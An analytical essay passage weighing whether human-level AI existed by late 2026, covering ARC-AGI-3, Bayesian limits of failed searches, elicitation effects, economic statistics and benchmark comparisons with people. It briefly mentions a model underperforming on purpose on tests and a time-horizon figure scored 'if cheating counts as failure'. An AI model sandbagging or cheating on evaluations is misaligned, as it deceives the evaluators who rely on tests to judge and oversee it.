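It also shows a flaw in Donkers's rule. It is reasonable to require a human-level intelligence to learn an unfamiliar game roughly as well as an ordinary person, but not to solve the whole benchmark, since the average tester doesn't come close. If progress had stopped with a model that scored 62.7% in every harness, that model would have beaten the average tester's 48%, and on harder games. Yet the benchmark would have remained unsolved, and by the rule we should have been very confident that AGI did not exist. The rule was sound when scores were near zero, but would have stopped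 being sound long before they reached 100%.

The benchmark may not measure what Chollet meant by efficiency, because it counts only actions in the game. A model can think for as long as it likes before each move, and it has already read far more than any person could, so Joscha Bach's complaint about models that have to take in the whole internet first still applies to Astra. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

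On an undated page of its website, the foundation says that we can declare AGI when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. By the foundation's own measure, Astra has done that. In its report on Astra, the foundation says roughly that its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and that these games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, are a small sample of such skills. That's a fair reply, but it would have been more convincing if the foundation had specified on the page which kind of efficiency counts and over how many skills.

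### Chess, pronouns and prime numbers

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest of many tests that people have taken to require general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, hardly anyone thought it had reached that core.

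Machines took less time to pass a test based on Winograd schemas, the ambiguous sentences in one of the Metaculus questions. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, arguing that a machine would need common sense to get them right. By 2019 several language models that researchers had trained for the purpose were scoring above 90%, though none of them could have done the work of an office job.

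In both cases people learned something about the test from the kind of machine that passed it. Deep Blue searched millions of chess positions, and the language models had picked up which words tend to go together. Something similar has happened with the older ARC puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes a network with only 7 million parameters that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, and Faisal reports that one with 76 million, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Systems this small can't plan a meal or follow a conversation. If they can solve a third or more of the puzzles, a high score is not very good evidence of general intelligence.

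A large model may also score highly because its training data included similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying what they were. The model's reasoning referred to the numbers by their ARC colours, so its training data evidently included many ARC puzzles. This is less likely to explain Astra's score, because the private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones.

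In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. Yudkowsky says this was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over some thirty years, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because the problem was chosen beforehand, nobody can ask, as they could about earlier proofs, whether AI had simply solved the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including the improvement of AI itself.

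The point about naming the problem in advance is good, and it applies to any test. But failure to prove the hypothesis could never have shown that a machine lacked human-level intelligence, because no human had proved the hypothesis either. The proof is evidence of extraordinary mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of breadth. Yudkowsky's own claim is about danger and about problems with a checkable answer, and a machine could be dangerous without being able to do everything that people can.

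A sceptic can also say that the machine needed a human to guide it, and Alpöge's account partly supports this. He writes that he had Claude and himself combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered them to the right place to try the same thing on the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So the proof doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded alone, and it is weak evidence about whether a machine can direct its own research. It is still strong evidence of mathematical ability, because professional mathematicians often get ideas from colleagues too, and no amount of guidance from Alpöge would have enabled an ordinary adult to finish the proof.

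Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast that shows how uneven these systems remain. Asked how likely such a proof was within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It said afterwards that its biggest error was failing to wonder why someone was asking. Human forecasters also did badly. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was for 2035, although Mowshowitz suspects that many of those forecasters had not updated their predictions for some time.

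Within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI had ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that the goalposts have never been moved so frantically. He adds that current AI is almost bound to fail this standard, since a mathematical question takes years to become that famous and the best models have been doing independent research for less than a year. He's right, and the standard would also exclude nearly every mathematician who ever lived, so it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence, or even for creativity as people normally use the word.

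### Replacing a test that a machine has passed

The foundation has a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, which means changing a standard because somebody has met it. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Under that standard, the foundation is supposed to replace each test as machines pass it. And in the spring, when the best model in the world could barely finish a level of ARC-AGI-3, Donkers had already said that solving the test wouldn't prove AGI.

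If failing a test is evidence that a model is not human-level, passing it must be some evidence that it is. Suppose you think a new model has a 10% chance of being human-level, and that a human-level model would pass the test 95% of the time. How much a pass should raise your estimate then depends on how often models below human level would also pass.

| Chance that a model below human level passes | Probability that the model is human-level if it fails | Probability that it is human-level if it passes |
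|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 12% |

The middle row fits the makers' rule, since a failure nearly rules out human-level intelligence and even a pass leaves it unlikely. But a pass raises the probability from 10% to 26%, so anyone who dismisses it altogether is ignoring evidence.

Donkers's forecast belongs in the top row. If only a completely new kind of system could solve these games, a system that solved them should be remarkable. Anyone who agreed with him in March had to conclude in September either that Astra was far more general than they had thought a big laboratory's model could be, or that the games took less general intelligence than they had supposed. The second conclusion is reasonable, and the history of chess makes it quite likely. It hardly affects the March verdict, because the figures for a failure are much the same in the first two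 rows. But anyone who reaches it has misjudged what machines can do without general intelligence, and should be less confident about the next test that looks impossible for machines.

Replacing a test is most clearly legitimate when the critic can point to something the successful machine still can't do. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, which an admirer could check and would have to accept as a reason for dropping chess as a criterion. Similarly, Astra can't learn in a lasting way. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this ability, because a player needs what it learns in one game only until that game is over. Someone who says merely that the games turned out not to require real intelligence has given no such reason, and could say the same about any test.

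The new test must also be one that ordinary people can pass. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. People invent things in small ways every day, as when they wedge a door open with a shoe or make up a game for a bored child. If ARC-AGI-4 contains problems of that sort, it will serve Chollet's standard as the earlier tests did. But if it requires ideas that few people ever have, a machine that fails it may still be human-level.

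Enthusiasts can move goalposts as well, by bringing them closer, as Jensen Huang did when he dropped his billion-dollar test between March and September.

If someone can't name a result that would change their mind, their belief is probably immune to evidence. Kamradt did name one, an AI that can do anything a human can. Chollet's version is easier to apply, but it doesn't specify how hard people must search for tasks that humans find easy and machines fail before concluding that none are left. The foundation needed eleven game developers, 486 human testers and 414 candidate games to produce ARC-AGI-3, and the benchmark lasted less than six months. That might suggest that such tasks are running out. But in the same year, every major model Jo tested failed the question about walking to the car wash, which can't have taken more than a minute to think of.

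## Inferring that no such system exists from not having found one

The ARC Prize Foundation had tested only a few models on its games when it wrote "We do not yet have AGI", but its conclusion covered every machine in the world, including any it had never heard of. Everyone who denies that AGI exists has to infer this about all systems from the ones people have examined.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

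The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that a general law is much easier to refute than to prove. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Many laws can also be stated as denials that something exists. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* restates the conservation of energy as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. One working machine would refute this claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it, because there could still be one somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns. Nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't mean there are none in another.

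"There is no human-level machine" denies that something exists, so one clear example would refute it. In practice, people have to agree that the example is genuine. Popper accepted that an apparent exception might come from a faulty measurement or a biased observer. He compared the decision to accept an exception to a jury's verdict, which a court can later overturn. In September 2026, Jensen Huang in effect presented GPT-6 Astra as an example of a human-level machine, but people disagreed about whether it qualified.

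The claim that no human-level machine exists is in one respect easier to support than a law of physics. The conservation of energy applies everywhere and at all times, but this claim concerns one planet on one date, and only a few organisations have the computers to train a leading model. A search of so few places could show that no such machine exists, but only if the searchers could recognise human-level ability, which is hard to do.

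Hales (2007) argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* that negative claims can be proved, contrary to popular belief. He reasons that if unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them, and since it contains none, they never existed. He admits that searches for Bigfoot can't give certainty, because a believer can always say it's hiding in the next stand of trees. But observation doesn't give certainty about positive claims either, such as our expectation that water will come out of the kitchen tap because it always has.

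Hales is right about this, but his argument depends on the premise that unicorns would have left fossils. Coelacanths, a group of large fish, disappear from the fossil record about 66 million years ago. Biologists thought they had died out until a trawler caught one off South Africa in 1938. The fossil record was a poor way to tell whether they had survived.

### What a failed search is worth

In a 2009 article, the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" using the example of fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. If finding such a fossil would support the view that the species share an ancestor, then looking and not finding one must count against that view to some extent. But so few animals become fossils that not finding one may be almost no evidence against it.

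The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. Your current estimate of a probability must equal the average of the estimates you would hold after a successful search and after a failed one, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding the ability would raise your estimate that it exists, not finding it must lower that estimate. How far it falls depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that the search would reveal the ability if it were there.

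Let p be the probability before the search that a system has the ability, and d the detection power. If the search never reports an ability that isn't there, Bayes's theorem gives the probability after a failed search as

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 50%. A failed search with a detection power d of 80% lowers the probability to about 17%, but one with a power of 30% lowers it only to about 41%. If nobody has looked, d is zero and the probability stays at 50%. Tests that nobody has run on Astra therefore count neither for nor against it.

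This affects forecasts too. In the example at the start, a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if it did not exist yet, and a 30% chance that it already existed, had an overall forecast of 58%. If a search with 80% power finds nothing, the chance that AGI already exists falls to 8% and the forecast to 45%. With 30% power, they fall only to 23% and 54%.

Several weak searches that find nothing can together be strong evidence that a system doesn't exist, but only if they would miss it for different reasons. Three independent searches, each with a power of 30%, lower the probability that it exists from 50% to about 26%. If all three have the same blind spot, the second and third add nothing, and the probability falls only to 41%. A search also gains power by covering more of the places where the system might be. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where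 99% of residents report no burglaries, which is better evidence that there were none than if only 10% had been asked.

Testers can check whether a test would detect human-level ability by giving it to ordinary people, much as chemists check a test for poison on a sample they have poisoned themselves. If most people fail, the test would also miss an equally able machine. OpenAI estimates that the average person would score 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a test that counted only a perfect score would be unlikely to detect an ordinary adult's ability. But a test that detects this ability in people may still miss it in a machine, because the software that runs a model on the test can handicap it in ways that don't affect people, such as by discarding its reasoning after every move.

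### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails a task in all 60 tries. If its true success rate were r, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − r)^60. This falls to 5% when r reaches about 4.9%, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 5%. For n tries with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

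Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. If 60 patients took a drug and nobody examined them afterwards, the absence of reported liver damage is very little evidence that the drug doesn't harm the liver.

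If a proof checker can pick out the right answer, 60 failures in a row don't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on 4% of attempts will fail 60 times in a row about 9% of the time, but it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

The rule also assumes that the tries are independent, which they seldom are. A typical set of 60 might consist of ten tries at each of six questions, with the same instructions every time. If a question misleads the model on the first try, it will probably mislead it on the tenth. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tries by 1 + ρ(m − 1), a formula that *GYROval* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish. Here m is the number of tries at each question, and ρ is how strongly the results for the same question are correlated. The table applies this formula to the 60 failures as a rough guide.

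| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent tries | Success rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the situation in the last row, where the results in each group are perfectly correlated, so each group counts as a single observation. Even that count can be too high, because a fault in the harness would affect all 60 tries and leave the tester with effectively one trial.

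### What "this model can't" leaves out

The evidence people have is nearly always about particular models, and they use it to support three claims of very different strength:

- This model can't do what people can do.
- No public system can.
- No system anywhere can.

Even the most modest of these needs good elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation makes a test less likely to detect a capability the model has, and testers have often underestimated how much.

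*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a calculator or telling it to think step by step. For each technique, it estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. The estimate was more than five times as much for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

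Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also confined to one kind of task. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write a better letter. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the companies have built many of these techniques into their products. But they show how wrong a tester could have been in 2022 about what models could do.

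In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an even larger change. On a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. In a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt, and every time when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show what a model is at least able to do but can't set an upper limit, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out a model's full ability.

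No test can prove that an ability is missing, but a failed test can be strong evidence of it if the test had a high chance of detecting the ability. A failure is still evidence when that chance is uncertain. If you think the chance is equally likely to be 80% or 30%, you can use the average, 55%, and a failure lowers the probability that the ability exists from 50% to 31%. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that failed tests don't provide strong evidence, though its conclusion makes more sense for its own subject, catastrophic risk. A forecaster can accept a 31% chance of being wrong, but someone deciding whether a model could help to make a weapon may not accept even 3%.

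More recent experiments give a better idea of how much testers still miss. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens (units of text) to work with than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
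| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely from model to model, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit many answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the models learned after each one whether it was correct, but only about nine when they didn't. The smaller gain is more relevant to a machine that has to work alone, because it would have no one to tell it whether each answer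 was correct.

These results suggest judging a failure by whether the model was still improving when it reached its token limit. On HealthBench all six models had stopped improving within the usual limit, so a tester can be fairly sure that a failure there wasn't caused by too few tokens. All six were still improving when they ran out of tokens on TerminalBench, so a failure there is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. McFadyen and colleagues add that a flat curve may reflect how they ran the test, and that a different harness might still improve the results. They also found that newer models usually got further with a large token allowance, so a fixed limit that was fair to the models of 2025 may increasingly understate what later models can do.

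Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that better models did not generally need less help to show what they could do, although he had expected them to. He ran five models in three harnesses on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, by 28 points, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only six points. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the simplest harness gave the models a web browser, while the other two gave them a web search tool and a text editor.

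A tester who wants to show that an ability is missing should therefore look for it under the most favourable conditions that are still fair. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests letting a person step in when something irrelevant blocks the model, such as a web page's check that visitors are human. A test that stops there measures the page's security rather than the model's ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make any test that relies on its best effort less likely to detect the ability.

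### From one model to AI in general

Researchers often generalize from a single model to "AI" without noticing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields, and estimates that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a category rather than the models tested. Yet the typical paper used a model well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only about a fifth disclosed whether that feature was on.

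The size of the gap is uncertain, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was only about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor also say that testing a model behind the frontier doesn't make a finding false, since the best model might have failed too. But a reader who sees "AI can't diagnose this disease" in an abstract usually can't tell whether anyone tried the best model.

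Doubts also add up when a claim covers every public system. Suppose you are 97% sure that each of ten leading systems is not human-level. If your doubts about them are independent, you should be only 74% sure that none of the ten is. If the doubts all come from one source, such as a suspicion that everybody's harness is poor, your confidence in the whole group may be close to 97%. Similarity between models makes it safer to generalise here, although it made repeated trials less informative. The leading models are built in much the same way, so a failure that comes from how they learn is likely to affect them all. Generalising was right for lasting learning but wrong for altered riddles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did well and others did badly.

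Public models can also be combined. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares the best single model on each of 16 benchmarks with a hypothetical system that runs 21 models and always selects a correct answer if any attempt produced one. The hypothetical system does much better because different models solve different questions. But selecting the answer requires knowing which one is correct, so nobody could use this system on a new question without a way to check the answers. The comparison shows what someone might build from public models, but not what any public system can do now.

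### Systems the public hasn't seen

Tests of public models don't cover the ones that companies keep private, such as OpenAI's internal model that is stronger than Astra. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with that model's achievements, but it is also a mistake to conclude that the stronger model falls short if Astra does. Greg Brockman may have had more than Astra in mind when he said that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. That possibility makes his opinion harder to dismiss, but also impossible for outsiders to check.

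We can include this gap in the detection power. Suppose that if a human-level machine existed, there would be a 60% chance that the public could use it, and that public tests would then reveal it 80% of the time. The search's power is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If we first put the chance that such a machine exists somewhere at 50%, a failed search lowers it to 34%. If we instead gave a single system that testers could use a 50% chance of being human-level, failing to detect this in the tests would lower that chance to 17%.

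The 60% is invented, but there are reasons to think the real figure isn't tiny. Companies make money by selling access to their best models, and they compete for customers and staff by announcing what they have. OpenAI disclosed its stronger model when it had a mathematical result to show. Outsiders also sometimes see a model early. For example, Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute, where McFadyen and colleagues work, a version of Mythos Preview to test.

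Secrets also get harder to keep over time. A company could easily hide a machine that it finished last week, but to hide one for five years, hundreds of employees would have to stay silent and the company would have to pass up the profits. It is therefore safer to say that no human-level machine existed a year ago than that none exists today. If leading companies normally release a model, or something better, within a year of building it, then the public models of late 2026 give a fair idea of the best that anyone had in late 2025, but much less idea of what the companies have now.

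A machine from an unknown developer is less likely. Lukas Donkers expected an unknown developer to solve ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI solved it. Nobody can rule out a new method that runs on a few ordinary computers, but a forecaster who gives that possibility much weight needs some reason beyond its being possible.

### Missing traces in the economy

Someone who can't inspect every machine can look for the effects a human-level one would have. A machine that could do roughly what people can do would presumably do a lot of their work, so it ought to show up in national economic statistics. Hales uses the same reasoning about unicorns, with fossils as the evidence to look for.

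Axios reported in November 2026 that US output had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because businesses were investing in AI. Building data centres shows only that investors expect AI to be valuable, so the growth it produces is not in itself a trace of a human-level system. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that the construction had so far raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports.

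Output per hour of work is a better measure to check, since a machine that did people's jobs would let firms produce more with the same staff. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

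The job figures are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to firms not hiring people rather than laying them off, and named AI as a possible cause.

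Even if AI caused the decline, it is weak evidence of a human-level machine. The decline goes back to the spring of 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4, which scored 27% on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. Heavy hiring during the pandemic and more expensive borrowing since then may also have contributed. A machine can also reduce hiring without matching people at everything. Software that drafts routine reports twice as fast could let a firm manage with fewer junior analysts, as spreadsheets did with bookkeepers.

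The productivity figure is evidence against the existence of a human-level machine that had been cheap and widely used for a year or two. It provides almost no evidence about Astra, because the third quarter ended less than four weeks after Astra's limited release. National statistics have almost no power to detect a machine that new, or a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

Slow adoption would also hide a machine that had existed for some time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on ability. Suppose a machine raises output per hour by 30% wherever firms use it. Using it for 2% of all work would raise national productivity by 0.6%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary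 fluctuations, while using it for 20% would raise productivity by 6%, which everybody would notice. In December 2026 Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, many of them presumably for only a few tasks.

New inventions can take decades to raise productivity, so the productivity figures don't prove that AGI doesn't exist. But the delay should be shorter for a human-level machine than for most inventions. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings around them. A firm has to change much less for a new employee, because she learns how it works and adapts. A machine with the same range of abilities could do that too, at least in jobs done at a computer, so firms should be able to adopt it faster than electricity. If they have to rebuild their procedures around a system before it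 is of much use, that is some evidence that the system can't yet do what a new employee can.

Even a machine that learned as well as a person would still face some obstacles to adoption. A hospital or a bank would want to know who was liable for the machine's mistakes, and it might cost more per hour than an employee. These obstacles could plausibly hold back adoption for a few years. If capable systems had been cheap and widely available for a decade and output per hour was still growing by about 2% a year, the same obstacles would be a much less convincing explanation.

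## How the strongest systems of late 2026 compare with people

Researchers can't yet learn much about the models of autumn 2026 from national statistics, but they can give a model and a person the same work and compare the results. The choice of people matters, because a system that loses to specialists may still do better than nearly everyone else, but if it loses to ordinary adults, it may lack something basic.

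### Where machines are ahead

Hardly anyone can compete with the best systems in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge as saying that Claude far outpaced him near the end of their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With its usual memory settings, Astra solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many moves as people needed.

When agents finish a software task, they typically take a fraction of the time that a skilled professional needs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise it in stages, and they need to look up fewer things.

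Agents have beaten experts at some kinds of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such results. In one, agents beat the best human result at finding settings that train a small language model quickly. In another, a group of agents found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

An ordinary adult would make no progress on most of these tasks. A computer can check or score the results of all of them, and machines do less well at work that a person has to judge.

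### Freelance projects and office jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete projects that freelancers have done for money. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240 in fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

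An agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They don't use a checklist, because in early trials some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the rejected work had obvious faults. For one project that called for an eight-minute video, an agent produced eight seconds, and nearly 18% of the submissions contained corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game.

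Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later (The Decoder gives 16.1%). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

This apparently sudden leap could come from fairly steady progress. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project along a bell curve, and clients accept anything above a fixed bar. We can then use each score to calculate how many standard deviations below the bar the agent's average work lies.

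| Agent | Projects accepted | Average work below the bar by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 1.39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 0.22 |

By this estimate, the average quality of the best agent's work rose by about one standard deviation between Manus and Fable 5, and by another 0.8 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The second improvement was smaller but added 25 points to the score, compared with 13 for the first, because far more projects lie near the middle of a bell curve than at its edge. The 2.5% score in October 2025 therefore made the agents look further from professional standards than they were.

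Some of the improvement came from the better harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used in its later tests. The newest scores may also be too high. In the original study, evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues expected them to agree less often as the agents' work became more complex. An evaluator can spot a corrupted file at once but might easily miss a structural error in a plausible set of house plans.

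A score of 41.3% is well short of what the freelance market could achieve, but it is probably higher than any individual could. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, and a freelancer who could do acceptable work in two of them would score only about 9% if all 23 were equally common. The index compares each piece of the agent's work with a specialist's, so failing most of the projects doesn't show that a system is less capable than an ordinary adult.

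Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could do every remote job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks to see the result (as when improving a website's position in search engines), though most office workers do these things.

A test at a single employer comes closer to an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its general index of ability. One small research group isn't typical of employers, and its staff are specialists too, but the result fits with the Remote Labor Index. These models do part of a great many jobs rather than nearly all of one, as a person does.

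*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that also aims to measure professional work, and to close the gap between success on benchmarks and effects on the economy. Agents can use both a computer's graphical interface and its command line, and programs score the results without a human judge. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agents passed 2.6% of the hardest tasks, according to a summary on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers.

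By 18 November the top score on LLM Reference's results page for *Agents' Last Exam* was 75.8. That score covers a 122-task version of the exam and gives credit for partial success, so it can't be compared directly with the share of the hardest tasks that agents passed, which was close to zero. An agent that met eight of ten requirements on every task would average 80% without finishing any of them. A client might pay for work that is 80% complete if the rest is easy to add, but not if the work is unusable without it.

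Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is also hard to interpret without knowing what an office worker would score. Astra would be far behind if office workers averaged 95%, but nearly equal to them if they averaged 50%.

### How long a task they can finish

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete 80% of the time. The agent itself may take much less time than the expert, or more.

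To find the horizons, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. These two numbers imply that k is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take an expert only half a minute or so. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

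The 50% horizon has grown very fast since then.

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

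Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes being surprised by this even though she follows the figures closely. In January she guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too cautious. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the figure for Astra and says that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

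The individual numbers are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), errors in the estimated human times could more than double a model's horizon or cut it by more than half, but other methods of analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

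Doubling the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two minutes to half an hour were about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to five hours required a great deal. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already well past half an hour.

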